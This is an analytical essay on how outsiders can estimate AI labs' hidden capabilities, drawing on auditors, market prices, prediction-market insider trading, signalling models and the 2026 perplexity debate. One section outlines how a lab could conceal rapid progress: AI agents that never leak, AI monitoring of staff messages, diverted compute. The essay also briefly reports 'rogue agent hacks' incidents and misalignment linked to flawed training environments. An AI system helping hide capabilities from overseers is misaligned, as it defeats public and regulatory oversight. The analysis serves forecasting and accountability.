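More companies may soon have outside auditors. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. Reuters reported in December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that the six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the first auditors may start work before they have standards to check against.

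How much forecasters learn from audits will depend on the auditors' contracts. An auditor who checks only whether a company follows its own procedures could approve the company without learning how capable its best model is. If the contracts allow an auditor to publish each model's score on a common scale and the date when staff first used it, even a short audit could narrow the range of estimates for the capability gap between the company's internal and public models.

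What auditors can learn also depends on how long they have access. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a list miclchen compiled with an AI model's help, collects the access periods that companies and testers have disclosed. METR spent three weeks on GPT-5. For Claude Opus 4.6, the UK AI Security Institute had three working days, and the testing group Apollo Research declined to give a formal assessment because designing suitable experiments would have taken too long. Under the EU's code of practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most such work. An auditor who finds no dangerous ability in three days may have missed one for lack of time.

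## What do market prices and insiders' trades reveal?

Outsiders can use market prices to learn about a lab's secrets without being let in, as auditors must be. Traders who know a secret can profit from it without anyone's permission, and their trades move prices that everybody can see. In the early 1950s, the economist Armen Alchian used share prices to work out a secret about the hydrogen bomb while at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US military.

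### Lithium and the hydrogen bomb

Alchian wanted to know which metal the new bomb would use as fuel, and RAND's physicists would not tell him. He used a government yearbook to find the companies that made the candidates, including lithium, beryllium, thorium and thallium, and then checked their share prices. Only the Lithium Corporation of America's price had shot up. Alchian circulated a memo called "The Stock Market Speaks", and RAND soon made him withdraw it.

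The memo is lost, but *The stock market speaks* (Newhard, 2014) reconstructs the study from old newspaper price lists. The United States tested its first lithium-fuelled hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, on 1 March 1954.

| | January and February 1954 | March 1954 | All of 1954 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithium Corporation (lithium) | +73% | +28% | +461% |
| Beryllium Corporation (beryllium) | +10% | −5% | +64% |
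| American Smelting (thallium) | +2% | +15% | +61% |
| Metal Hydrides (thorium) | −12% | +20% | +62% |
| Dow Jones index | +5% | +2% | +43% |

The prices pointed to the right metal, but perhaps not because of leaks. On 28 January 1954 the *Wall Street Journal* called lithium the key to a new top-secret hydrogen bomb, so some buyers may have acted on that report. The company had also reported in November that its profit for the first nine months of 1953 was $113,071, up from $16,446 a year earlier.

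Alchian's own account doesn't quite match the record either. He remembered the price reaching about $13 in December, before the test, but it ended December at $5.125 and did not pass $13 until 23 March.

The case was unusually easy because Alchian was looking for the effect of one weapons programme and had only a few possible answers to choose from. The bomb also needed a specific good from a small supplier, the Lithium Corporation. Its sales in 1953 were only $2.3 million, so government orders could transform the company. Newhard left out Westinghouse and DuPont, which also made candidate materials, because they were too large and diversified for their share prices to show the effect.

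### How an event study works

Economists now call this kind of analysis an event study. It compares a share's return, meaning the percentage change in its price, with the return it would have had without the event:

abnormal return = actual return − expected return

Analysts usually estimate a share's expected return from how it has moved with the whole market in the past. Suppose a chip maker's shares normally move 1.5 percent for every 1 percent move in the market, and a lab announces a model that needs far fewer chips.

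| Day | Market return | Expected return | Actual return | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.0% | −3.0% | −7.0% | −4.0% |
| 2 | +1.0% | +1.5% | −0.5% | −2.0% |
| 3 | 0.0% | 0.0% | −3.0% | −3.0% |
| Total | | | | −9.0% |

If the shares' unexplained daily moves have a standard deviation of 2.5 percent, the standard deviation over three days is 2.5 × √3, or 4.3 percent. The total move of −9 percent is 2.1 times that, which is just statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level, though the first day's move alone would not have been.

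Struby (2024) applied the method to Alchian's case in *Explosive returns*, using January to July 1953 to estimate normal returns. The Lithium Corporation's abnormal returns became statistically significant in mid-November 1953, months before the test. But when Struby ended the baseline a month earlier, the result was no longer significant at the 5 percent level. When Struby added data from later in 1954 to the baseline, the returns were mostly insignificant until the end of March. A careful statistician could therefore have rejected Alchian's answer, even though it was correct.

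### The fall in chip shares in autumn 2026

AI companies are harder to study this way. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, which is as diversified as Westinghouse was. OpenAI and Anthropic spent years as private companies with no daily share price. Analysts can look at suppliers such as Nvidia instead, but a supplier's share price depends on all its customers.

In October and November 2026, the PHLX index of chip shares lost a quarter of its value, according to 24/7 Wall St. The Next Web reported that the Nasdaq Composite, an index of mostly technology shares, fell 5.5 percent on 5 November alone and stood about 12 percent below its October record. If chip shares normally move 1.5 times as much as the Nasdaq, the Nasdaq's decline would account for an 18 percent fall in the chip index, leaving about 7 percentage points unexplained. This comparison is doubtful because the Nasdaq contains many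 AI companies, so subtracting its return also removes part of any effect of AI.

Reuters reported that investors were worried about financing, the returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data centre construction. None of these worries was about what the models could do, and the fall in prices didn't mean that progress had stalled. By November, as Mills reported for Axios, an Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased Claude model to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

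It is unclear whether a lab's secret breakthrough should raise or lower chip share prices. A better model could increase demand for chips, but a more efficient method or a model that the lab considered too dangerous to sell could reduce it. Event studies are more useful for a sudden announcement with an obvious effect on profits than for a slow decline with several causes.

### Should interest rates be higher if transformative AI is near?

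Bond prices depend on the whole economy, so they avoid the problem of choosing a company. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that investors who expected transformative AI soon would push up real interest rates, which are rates after inflation. The argument has five steps:

1. Transformative AI would either make the economy grow much faster or, if it escaped human control, might kill everyone.
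2. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save and more reason to borrow. People who expect to die also have less reason to save.
3. When fewer people want to lend and more want to borrow, real interest rates rise.
4. Real rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low when the three economists first made the argument, in January 2023.
5. Financial markets are good at combining what investors know.

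Investors therefore did not expect transformative AI within about 30 years. Chow and colleagues accept that the fifth step could be false, in which case investors were badly underestimating AI.

A standard formula links the real interest rate, r, to growth:

r = ρ + θg

Here ρ measures people's impatience, g is the yearly growth of consumption, and θ is how quickly extra money loses value to people as they get richer. If ρ is 1 percent, θ is 1 and growth is 2 percent, the real rate is 3 percent. If everyone were certain that growth would average 8 percent for 30 years, the 30-year rate would be 9 percent.

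The effect is much smaller when people are unsure whether the economy will take off. A bond pays the same amount either way, but people value the money far more if growth stays ordinary, so the bond's price mostly reflects that outcome. The table uses the same numbers, with growth averaging either 2 or 8 percent.

| Chance of 8 percent growth | 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.3% |
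| 50% | 4.8% |
| 100% | 9.0% |

Real rates often move by 0.3 percentage points for other reasons. Low rates are therefore good evidence that investors are not confident of a take-off, but weak evidence that they give it less than a 10 percent chance.

Critics have disputed most of the steps. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth can take different forms. If AI brought new goods, such as treatments for ageing, people might save more to afford them. People who fear extinction may keep saving, because money is useful only if they survive. Low rates could also reflect a chance of rapid growth roughly offset by a chance of long stagnation.

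The fifth step is probably the weakest. A fund that bets against 30-year bonds because it expects transformative AI can lose money for years before other investors come to agree, so few funds will try. Even in a perfectly efficient market, prices reflect only what traders know, so bond prices can't reveal what a lab's unreleased model can do if traders have no idea.

In an event study, *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi found that long-term bond yields typically fell around major model releases in 2023 and 2024 and stayed lower for weeks. According to the theory, yields should have risen if each release had convinced investors that a take-off was closer. But there were few releases, and many other things were moving bond prices in those weeks. A rise in yields would be ambiguous too, because heavy borrowing by governments or to build data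 centres can also cause one.

### Betting on release dates

Prediction markets cover narrower questions. On Polymarket or Kalshi, the two best-known exchanges, a "Yes" share pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 64 cents implies a probability of about 64 percent. Traders can bet on when a lab will release a model, which many of the lab's employees know in advance.

Some insiders seem to have traded on what they knew. Drew reports in *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions* that a few accounts bet that OpenAI would release a new model by 13 December 2025. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, and four of the accounts made over $13,000 between them. OpenAI later fired an employee for using confidential information on prediction markets, but didn't say which trades were involved. Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction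 Market Insider Trading*, which quotes WIRED's report, also mentions 13 new accounts that appeared before OpenAI launched its web browser.

In the largest case, American prosecutors charged Michele Spagnuolo, a Google engineer, in May 2026 with using confidential data to bet on the company's list of the year's most popular searches. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges in *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading* that Spagnuolo risked about $2.75 million and made about $1.2 million. BeInCrypto reported that the same account had earlier won over $150,000 on the release date of a Gemini 3.0 model, but the prosecutors' announcement does not mention those bets. In September, Spagnuolo's lawyers asked the court to dismiss the charges.

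To look for a wider pattern, Mitts and Ofir, in *From Iran to Taylor Swift*, screened over 93,000 Polymarket markets for large, well-timed and profitable bets. They flagged 210,718 pairings of a trader with a market, in which the traders won 69.9 percent of the time and made about $143 million more than expected by chance. Profit was one of the criteria for flagging, so the high win rate is partly a result of the selection. They also acknowledge that some of the bets may be coincidences or parts of larger strategies.

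### How an informed trade moves the price

When someone places a large buy order, other traders raise their selling prices in case the buyer knows something. Some also copy the bet. ACDC's *Prediction market traders mimic potential military insiders, threatening operational security* found traders copying suspected insiders in markets on military action.

One way to measure the result is to ask how much of the price change came before the news. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Information Leakage at Population Scale*, uses this score:

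leakage = (price just before the news − opening price) ÷ (final price − opening price)

If a market opens at 20 cents, stands at 60 cents just before a lab announces its model and pays out at $1, the score is 40 ÷ 80, or 0.5, meaning that half of the price change came before the announcement. That early change need not have come from insiders. In April 2026, the odds that OpenAI would announce GPT-5.5 by the 23rd rose from 64 to 93 percent within a week. *Market Odds Surge for GPT-5.5 Release Amid Speculation and Leaks* (Miller, 2026) attributes the rise to a public leak from OpenAI's coding tool.

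The score is also hard to use. Nechepurenko could calculate it for only 88 of 12,708 markets, and the answer held up in only 12 of those when the assumed time of the news changed slightly. It worked for just one of 32 markets with documented insider cases.

An insider can also trade without moving the price much. *Polymarket-v1 Database* (2026) estimates that a typical burst of orders permanently moves the price by about 0.15 percentage points. A steady price is therefore weak evidence that nobody knows the date.

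Many markets are too small to be reliable. Struct, a site that tracks Polymarket, shows $6 million of trading by 3,568 people on whether Google would release Gemini 3.0 by a deadline in autumn 2025. A separate market on whether the release would come on exactly 25 November attracted $106,000 from 271 people. In a market of that size, a single employee or confident guesser can set the odds.

Forecasters can learn little about capability even from an accurate price. If the odds of a release within a week jump from 40 to 90 percent, the lab has probably finished its model. That helps to date the internal-public gap, but the model could still be excellent or mediocre.

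### Rules and false signals

The exchanges have been ambivalent about insiders. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* describes how they courted people with inside information, on the grounds that such bets make prices more accurate. Companies take a different view. OpenAI, for example, forbids employees to use confidential information for personal gain on prediction markets.

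Enforcement is getting stricter. Fortune (2026) reported that Kalshi, which American regulators supervise, caught an employee of the YouTube star MrBeast who had traded about $4,000 with "near-perfect" success, and that his company then fired him. Mitts and Ofir note that Polymarket, where most of the documented suspicious trading took place, has been in a legal grey area. If the rules drive insiders away, release-date odds will contain less secret information than they did in 2025, and their past accuracy will be a poor guide to their future accuracy.

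An insider might also trade to mislead. A lab that wanted a rival to relax could have someone bet against an early release, which might cost only a few thousand dollars in a small market. An employee could also push the price the wrong way for profit, then buy the correct side at a lower price. No such case involving an AI lab is known, but the tactic is feasible. *Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket* (2026) cites experiments in which deliberate trades moved prices, which did not quickly return to their earlier levels. Inkl's *Polymarket faces fresh insider trading scrutiny* (2026) describes a report that bets of about $40,000 on Benjamin Netanyahu staying in office may have been meant to influence the odds.

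### When founders and staff sell shares

Insiders also trade shares in their own companies, usually legally, and they often sell for reasons unrelated to what they know about the company's prospects. A founder or early employee may have almost all of their wealth in one company, so selling some shares is sensible even if they expect the company to do very well. They may also need cash for taxes or a house.

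Suppose 70 percent of founders would sell some shares in a given year if they knew the next model was disappointing, and 60 percent if they knew it was excellent. The likelihood ratio is about 1.2, so a forecaster who gave disappointment a 20 percent chance should raise it to only 23 percent after learning that a founder sold shares.

When an insider decided to sell matters more than the fact of the sale. American rules let executives of listed companies schedule share sales through a written plan, which they must adopt when they have no important secret information. Directors and senior officers must wait at least 90 days before the first sale. A scheduled sale during a bad week for the company is therefore not evidence that the seller foresaw the trouble.

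A discretionary sale, which the seller decides on at the time, can be more informative. If 10 percent of founders would suddenly sell half of their shares before a disappointing model and only 3 percent before an excellent one, the ratio is 3.3, and the same forecaster should raise the probability of a disappointing model from 20 to 45 percent. Such sales are rare, partly because companies often restrict the dates on which staff may trade.

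Private companies sometimes arrange for staff to sell shares to investors at a fixed price. The company chooses the date, so the timing is weak evidence of what employees think, but the proportion who accept may be informative. Employees who decline are passing up a chance to diversify and keeping their own money at risk, so low take-up is stronger evidence of confidence than high take-up is of doubt.

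## Why would informed people misreport, and in which direction?

Insiders who sell or keep their shares give outsiders evidence without meaning to. But when insiders speak, they usually want something from the listener, and what they want affects how much to trust their claims and in which direction to correct them.

### Motives by audience

A lab has reasons to overstate the capabilities of its unreleased models to investors and job candidates. Investors pay more for shares in a company that seems close to a breakthrough, and many researchers want to work for whoever is ahead. Customers like strong products too, but a promise of something much better next quarter may persuade them to wait. According to a well-known business story, buyers stopped ordering Osborne computers in 1983 after the company talked about a better machine that was not ready.

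Regulators and a worried public give the lab reasons to make low claims, because a frightening model invites new rules.

| Audience | Claims that usually pay | When the opposite pays |
|---|---|---|
| Investors | High | In share-offering documents, where leaving out a risk can lead to lawsuits |
| Recruits | High | When candidates care most about caution |
| Customers | High for products on sale | When news of the next model would delay orders |
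| Regulators | Low | When the lab wants a defence contract, or rules that would hurt smaller competitors |
| Rivals | Low, so that they don't hurry | When a big lead might persuade them to give up |
| The public | Low | When a warning makes the lab look responsible |

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #192*, noted that Anthropic's messaging to investors in its share-offering filing differed from its other rhetoric. This is partly because a company that sells shares to the public can be liable for omitting an important risk, so its lawyers err toward listing too many. Anthropic's warning that it might "imminently" see a dramatic acceleration is therefore unlikely to be mere hype, but it isn't quite a forecast.

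Warnings of danger are hard to interpret because they can promote a model as well as protect people from it. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared misuse. The decision made headlines, and OpenAI released the full model nine months later, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it also launched an initiative worth more than $100 million that helped defenders secure critical software and also advertised the model.

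A lab that wants publicity might warn of a dangerous model even if it doesn't have one, so a motive to exaggerate lowers the warning's likelihood ratio, though the warning may still be true.

### How much can a biased speaker convey?

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyzes how much a listener can learn from cheap talk, which is talk that carries no penalty for lying. In its model, the speaker knows the truth and the listener knows which way the speaker is biased.

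In a simple example, a lab's best unreleased model is between 0 and 10 months ahead of its public one, with every value equally likely. The true lead is t, on a scale where 1 means 10 months. A listener hears a message from the lab and forms an estimate, y. The listener's loss is (y − t)², so the listener wants an accurate estimate. The lab's loss is (y − t − b)², so the lab wants the estimate to be too high by b, its bias. Here b is 0.05, or half a month.

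If listeners believed exact figures, a lab with a five-month lead would claim five and a half. Listeners can't solve this by subtracting half a month, because the lab would then claim six. Exact claims become worthless, and only broad categories can be credible. A listener who hears a category guesses its midpoint. A lab exactly on the boundary between two categories must find both midpoints equally good, or labs near the boundary would misreport. That condition gives:

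width of a category = width of the category below it + 4b

Here 4b is 0.2. If there are three categories and the lowest has width w, the widths add up to w + (w + 0.2) + (w + 0.4) = 1, so w is about 0.13. With four categories, w would have to be negative, so three is the maximum.

| Message | Range on the scale | True lead | Listener's best guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Small" | 0 to 0.13 | 0 to 1.3 months | 0.7 months |
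| "Moderate" | 0.13 to 0.47 | 1.3 to 4.7 months | 3.0 months |
| "Large" | 0.47 to 1 | 4.7 to 10 months | 7.3 months |

The highest claim, "large", has to cover the widest range of leads to deter labs with smaller leads from using it. A lab with a four-month lead would like listeners to think it has four and a half months. If it said "large", they would guess 7.3 months, which is higher than the lab wants, so it says "moderate" instead. The three messages cut the listener's typical error from 2.9 months to 1.3. If the bias exceeds 0.25, or two and a half months, even two categories are impossible and listeners learn nothing from what the lab says.

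If a lab wants to look harmless to a regulator, and its bias is the same size but in the opposite direction, the categories are reversed. "Low" covers 0 to 0.53, while "high" covers only 0.87 to 1. A report of low risk is therefore less precise than a report of high risk.

Joseph Farrell and Robert Gibbons (1989) showed in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* that a speaker can be more credible in public than in private. Suppose a lab has an upward bias of 0.3 towards investors and a downward bias of 0.2 towards regulators. It can convey nothing to investors in private. If both groups hear the same statement and respond the same way, and the lab cares about them equally, the biases average to an upward bias of 0.05 and the lab can credibly send three distinct messages. A forecaster should therefore usually give more weight to a document that both groups will read than to a leaked investor presentation.

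The model leaves out reputation. A lab that expects outsiders to test its AI system in two months has more reason to be accurate than one describing a system it will never release. Outsiders also have to guess the size of the bias, and a wrong guess can leave them worse off than ignoring the statement would.

### When silence is bad news

Some claims can be checked. For example, a lab can withhold a score that an outside tester gave its model, but it can't easily invent one. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed why, in such cases, a listener should treat silence as bad news.

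If many labs have scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and listeners assume that silent labs average 50, every lab above 50 gains by publishing. Once those labs have published, the silent ones average only 25, so every lab above 25 publishes too. This continues until only the labs with the lowest scores stay silent.

The result holds only if publishing doesn't harm the lab. If publishing hurts a lab as much as losing 30 points would, all labs below 60 keep quiet. Silent labs then average 30, and a lab at exactly 60 gains nothing by publishing because it would also end up with 30. If the harm exceeds 50 points, nobody publishes and silence carries no information. AI labs often have strong reasons of this kind for secrecy. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), acknowledged that publishing measurements of the company's training progress would give competitors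 a clearer view of its position.

A lab with a valuable new method may have the most to lose by hinting at it, so the labs with the strongest and weakest results might both stay silent. Listeners may also be unsure whether a silent lab has measured the quantity at all. News can also be bad for one audience and good for another, so a lab that won't describe its best model may be hiding a disappointment from investors or a danger from regulators.

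The best-known inference from silence was about a project that succeeded. Georgy Flerov, a young Soviet physicist, had helped discover in 1940 that uranium atoms sometimes split without being hit by a neutron. In early 1942, while serving as an air force lieutenant, he visited a library in Voronezh to see how foreign physicists had responded to the discovery. He found that American and British journals had stopped carrying significant papers on fission, and that the leading researchers in the field no longer published in them. Flerov concluded that the work had become secret because the Americans were trying to build a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin. He was right, and American physicists had begun withholding their papers in 1940.

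Physicists had published nearly a hundred papers on fission in the year after its discovery, so the silence Flerov noticed was a sharp change and strong evidence of a secret bomb project. Many physicists had moved to wartime radar work, which would also have reduced the number of papers, but was less likely to stop them almost completely. If near-total silence was 80 percent likely with a secret bomb project and 20 percent likely without one, the likelihood ratio was 4. Soviet intelligence also had reports from spies in Britain by then, so Stalin's government did not depend on Flerov's reasoning.

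A forecaster can look for similar changes at AI labs, such as a productive research team that suddenly stops publishing. This would usually be weaker evidence than in Flerov's case because labs have an ordinary commercial reason for secrecy. If a lab has never published a figure, its continued silence is almost no evidence.

### Proxies that labs know outsiders are watching

Once people know that others are watching a proxy, they may change the proxy without changing what it measures. The economist Charles Goodhart described this problem in 1975, and it is now known as Goodhart's law. Some of the proxies that outsiders use to study AI labs are easier to manipulate in this way than others.

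Developers can easily report benchmark scores selectively. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants of its models on a popular public leaderboard before it released Llama 4. Suppose 27 equally good variants have scores that differ only by chance, with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest-scoring variant will, on average, look 20 points better than it is, even if nobody reports a false number.

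A lab can post a decoy job for almost nothing. It can also hide a project by using a vague job title or recruiting through private contacts, though it will reach fewer candidates. Analysts who publicise what they learned from a lab's postings give the lab a reason to make later ones less revealing.

Leaks are also easy to stage. In August 2024 Sam Altman posted a photograph of strawberries while rumours were circulating about an OpenAI project called Strawberry. There was a real model in that case, which OpenAI released as o1 the next month, but a false hint would have been just as easy to post. False leaks could also help a lab hide a real acceleration. Suppose an acceleration would produce a genuine leak in half of all quarters, and false rumours appear in 5 percent of quarters regardless. An apparent leak then has a likelihood ratio of about 10 in favour of an acceleration. If someone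 plants enough rumours to raise the 5 percent to 45, genuine whistleblowers become hard to pick out and the ratio falls to 1.6.

Spending totals are harder to fake because auditors check them, but companies have more freedom in how they categorize spending. The telephone company WorldCom booked $3.8 billion of ordinary costs as investment before it collapsed in 2002. An AI lab could mislead outsiders without breaking any rule. It could reasonably count both research agents and customer service agents as "inference", since both run finished models. An outsider who treated that category as customer use would miss the growth of automated research.

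### The argument over perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed turning a closely guarded internal measurement into a public yardstick. A language model predicts text one token at a time, and log-perplexity measures how well it does so:

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n

Each p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A lower log-perplexity is better. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 50 percent would have a log-perplexity of 0.69. Researchers also call log-perplexity pre-training loss, because they measure it before reinforcement learning begins.

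Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed OpenAI's figures for 13 models, measured on a fixed sample of the company's own code. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. A fall from about 0.90, the level of OpenAI's o3 model, to 0.69 would take nearly ten years at the old rate and about 16 months at the new one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve might be an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admitted the sample was small.

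Pachocki expected further transformative capabilities at around 0.68 to 0.7. Under the proposal, labs would agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until they could better understand and monitor AI behaviour. Eight days later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also called for agreed limits on how intelligent AI could become, with safeguards required before each increase (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

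Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which publishes Anthropic's own loss curve and lists three drawbacks of such a limit. One is that loss misses everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figures behind this point, with capability scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI.

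| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a floor on a model's capability but not a ceiling. An outsider can therefore rule out a weak model when the loss is low, but a model with a high loss could still be strong.

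Kaplan also objects that a lab could easily get round the limit by changing its training method in ways that worsen the loss figure without weakening the model (凤凰网科技, *Anthropic回应AI限速设想*, 2026). A cap on pre-training would also push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of misaligned behaviour. In support, Kaplan disclosed that flawed training environments had contributed to some recent incidents at Anthropic. This admission is more believable because it is embarrassing, but it also helps Anthropic's side of the argument.

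Loss per token can also mislead when comparing labs. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two labs' models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 90. A model that divides the passage into 100 tokens has a loss per token of 0.90, while one that divides it into 130 has a loss per token of 0.69 and appears to have reached the danger zone. Davidmanheim objected that OpenAI had left others to explain why a fair rule would need adjusting. OpenAI employees replied that they had not proposed a specific rule and that the adjustment was easy.

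Which way a lab would want to distort its reported loss depends on how the number is used. A low loss impresses investors and recruits as a sign of progress, but a lab under a binding limit would want its loss to look high. The curves from late 2026 are therefore better evidence than figures reported after a limit took effect would be. They also show how one lab's disclosure can put pressure on another. After OpenAI published, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo said it had shared more than Anthropic, and the policy advocate Nathan Calvin suspected that METR's unredacted report on Anthropic contained similar figures. Anthropic published its curve within two weeks.

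### How a lab might hide rapid progress

A lab whose research suddenly accelerated would have reasons to hide it. If the news got out, rivals might speed up, governments might step in, and spies would try harder to steal the model. The lab could keep selling weaker models while a small group of senior researchers directed thousands of AI agents, which would never resign or call a reporter. It could move junior researchers to other projects to avoid a suspicious wave of departures. Each team would know only its own part, and AI monitors could search staff messages for signs of a leak.

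Data centres are too big to hide, but the lab would probably have built them before the acceleration began, and a data centre running research agents looks the same from outside as one running agents for customers. An analyst might notice if the lab had far more compute than its sales could explain, but outside estimates are uncertain enough to conceal a diversion of perhaps a third of a lab's compute. An employee who warned the public would need documents or logs to be believed, because people have heard many excited claims about AI before.

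Money and people are bigger obstacles to secrecy. A lab that needs tens of billions of dollars has to show somebody what it has achieved, and dozens of employees would understand enough to talk, so a lab seems unlikely to hide its progress completely for more than a few months. But progress can stay partly hidden without a conspiracy. For example, the loss curve for OpenAI's models began to fall much faster in February 2026, but the public did not see it until November. Outsiders had used some of the improved models by then, but they could not tell how much of the improvement came from pre-training.

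A limit on finished models would also leave labs a way to hide progress. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, argued that labs would keep accumulating better algorithms while they waited. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) identifies the same weakness. A lab could obey the limit for a year, report every number correctly, and then make a sudden jump when the limit was lifted.

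### Was Anthropic exaggerating about Mythos?

Outsiders can sometimes test whether a developer has exaggerated. Anthropic claimed that Mythos Preview was a leap forward in both finding and exploiting software flaws. Sceptics replied that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on several tests and that its release had not led to a catastrophe. In June 2026 Epoch AI collected the public evidence and examined the two skills separately.

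For exploitation, it combined about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks into one scale and compared the models with the trend since early 2025. It estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months, and that GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5. Some of the data came from Anthropic, including results on a test it designed, but Mythos Preview also made large gains on the UK AI Security Institute's simulated networks. This part of Anthropic's claim was therefore well founded.

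The sceptics had honest reasons for doubt. Some of the results they relied on came from an early internal version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5 in capability. Several of the tests were also too easy to show a difference between the two models, and harder ones appeared only later.

The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. At 21 notable organisations, recorded serious flaws were 142 percent above the 2025 baseline in April and 262 percent above it in May. A much better model could explain the increase, but Anthropic was also giving its partners up to $100 million of free usage, so they were searching much harder. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. The maintainers of curl, which is heavily checked, had already used several AI scanners before they tried Mythos Preview, and it found one minor flaw. The model did raise fewer false alarms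 than its predecessors, which saves people time.

Anthropic's advance was real, but its announcement used the word "leap" for both a clear gain in exploiting flaws and a doubtful one in finding them. A forecaster who discounted the whole claim by half would have been too sceptical about exploitation and perhaps still too generous about finding flaws. It is usually better to split a claim into parts that can be tested with different evidence.

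### Lies and honest errors

Insiders may misreport deliberately or by mistake, and the two problems call for different corrections. A deliberate distortion should change with the audience, so a forecaster can compare what a company tells investors with what it tells regulators. An honest error should also appear in private. Anthropic's staff first overestimated Mythos Preview's research contributions in internal discussions, where they were not selling anything, and the company later corrected those estimates. Some cases fall between the two, such as Anthropic's accurate but easily misread statement that AI had not yet doubled the company's pace of research.

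Many honest errors come from an unclear definition. A commenter on Redwood Research's blog argued that "fraction of work done by AIs" is a nearly useless measure, because having AI changes what work a company does. Two employees who agree on every fact could give answers of 30 and 90 percent, depending on whether they count work that nobody would have done without AI.

Lab employees are also a self-selected group, because people who expect AI to advance quickly are more likely to join a lab and stay there. If equally informed researchers' estimates are normally distributed around the truth, and only those above the median join, the average employee's estimate will be too high by 0.8 standard deviations, even though every employee is sincere. Interviewing more employees would make that average more precise but would not reduce the bias.

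## How should a forecast change when actions and statements disagree?

Motives and honest mistakes both distort what insiders say, so many forecasters prefer to watch what AI companies do. A company's actions sometimes conflict with its statements. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic said on 14 August 2026 that it would not have to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a new report. On 2 September, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents that came to light in late July. The pause had probably begun before the statement. The statement was conditional, so it may have been accurate, but an outsider who relied on it would have been wrong about what Anthropic was doing.

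The argument for trusting actions over statements has four premises:

1. The actor knows more about the hidden quantity than outsiders do.
2. The action would be costly if the actor's belief were false.
3. The actor bears that cost.
4. No other motive explains the action.

### Spence's model

The second premise comes from an economics paper, Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973), which describes an employer who cannot tell which applicants are productive. A productive worker is worth 2 to the employer and a less productive one is worth 1. Education makes nobody more productive in this example, but each unit costs productive workers 0.5 in money and effort and costs the others 1. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else.

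| Worker | Pay without education | Pay with 1.5 units, minus its cost | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less productive | 1 | 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 | No education |
| More productive | 1 | 2 − 0.75 = 1.25 | Education |

The employer can trust the credential because only productive workers find it worth getting. Any requirement between 1 and 2 units has this effect. If the employer asked for only 0.8 units, both groups would meet the requirement and the employer couldn't tell them apart.

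An expensive action supports a company's statement only if the action would be less worthwhile if the statement were false. A $10 billion project is not evidence of a company's beliefs if the project would be equally worthwhile whatever the company believed.

The same reasoning applies to a lab that pauses training and says its model is dangerous. Suppose a pause costs $20 million a week if the model is harmless, but only $10 million if it is dangerous, because the lab would have lost some of that time to repairs anyway. A four-week pause would then cost $80 million with a harmless model and $40 million with a dangerous one. If the pause earns the lab public trust worth $60 million, it is credible, because the lab gains only if the model is dangerous. But if the lab is about to sell shares and the trust is worth $100 million, it gains from a four-week pause in either case, and the pause would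 have to last more than five weeks to be convincing.

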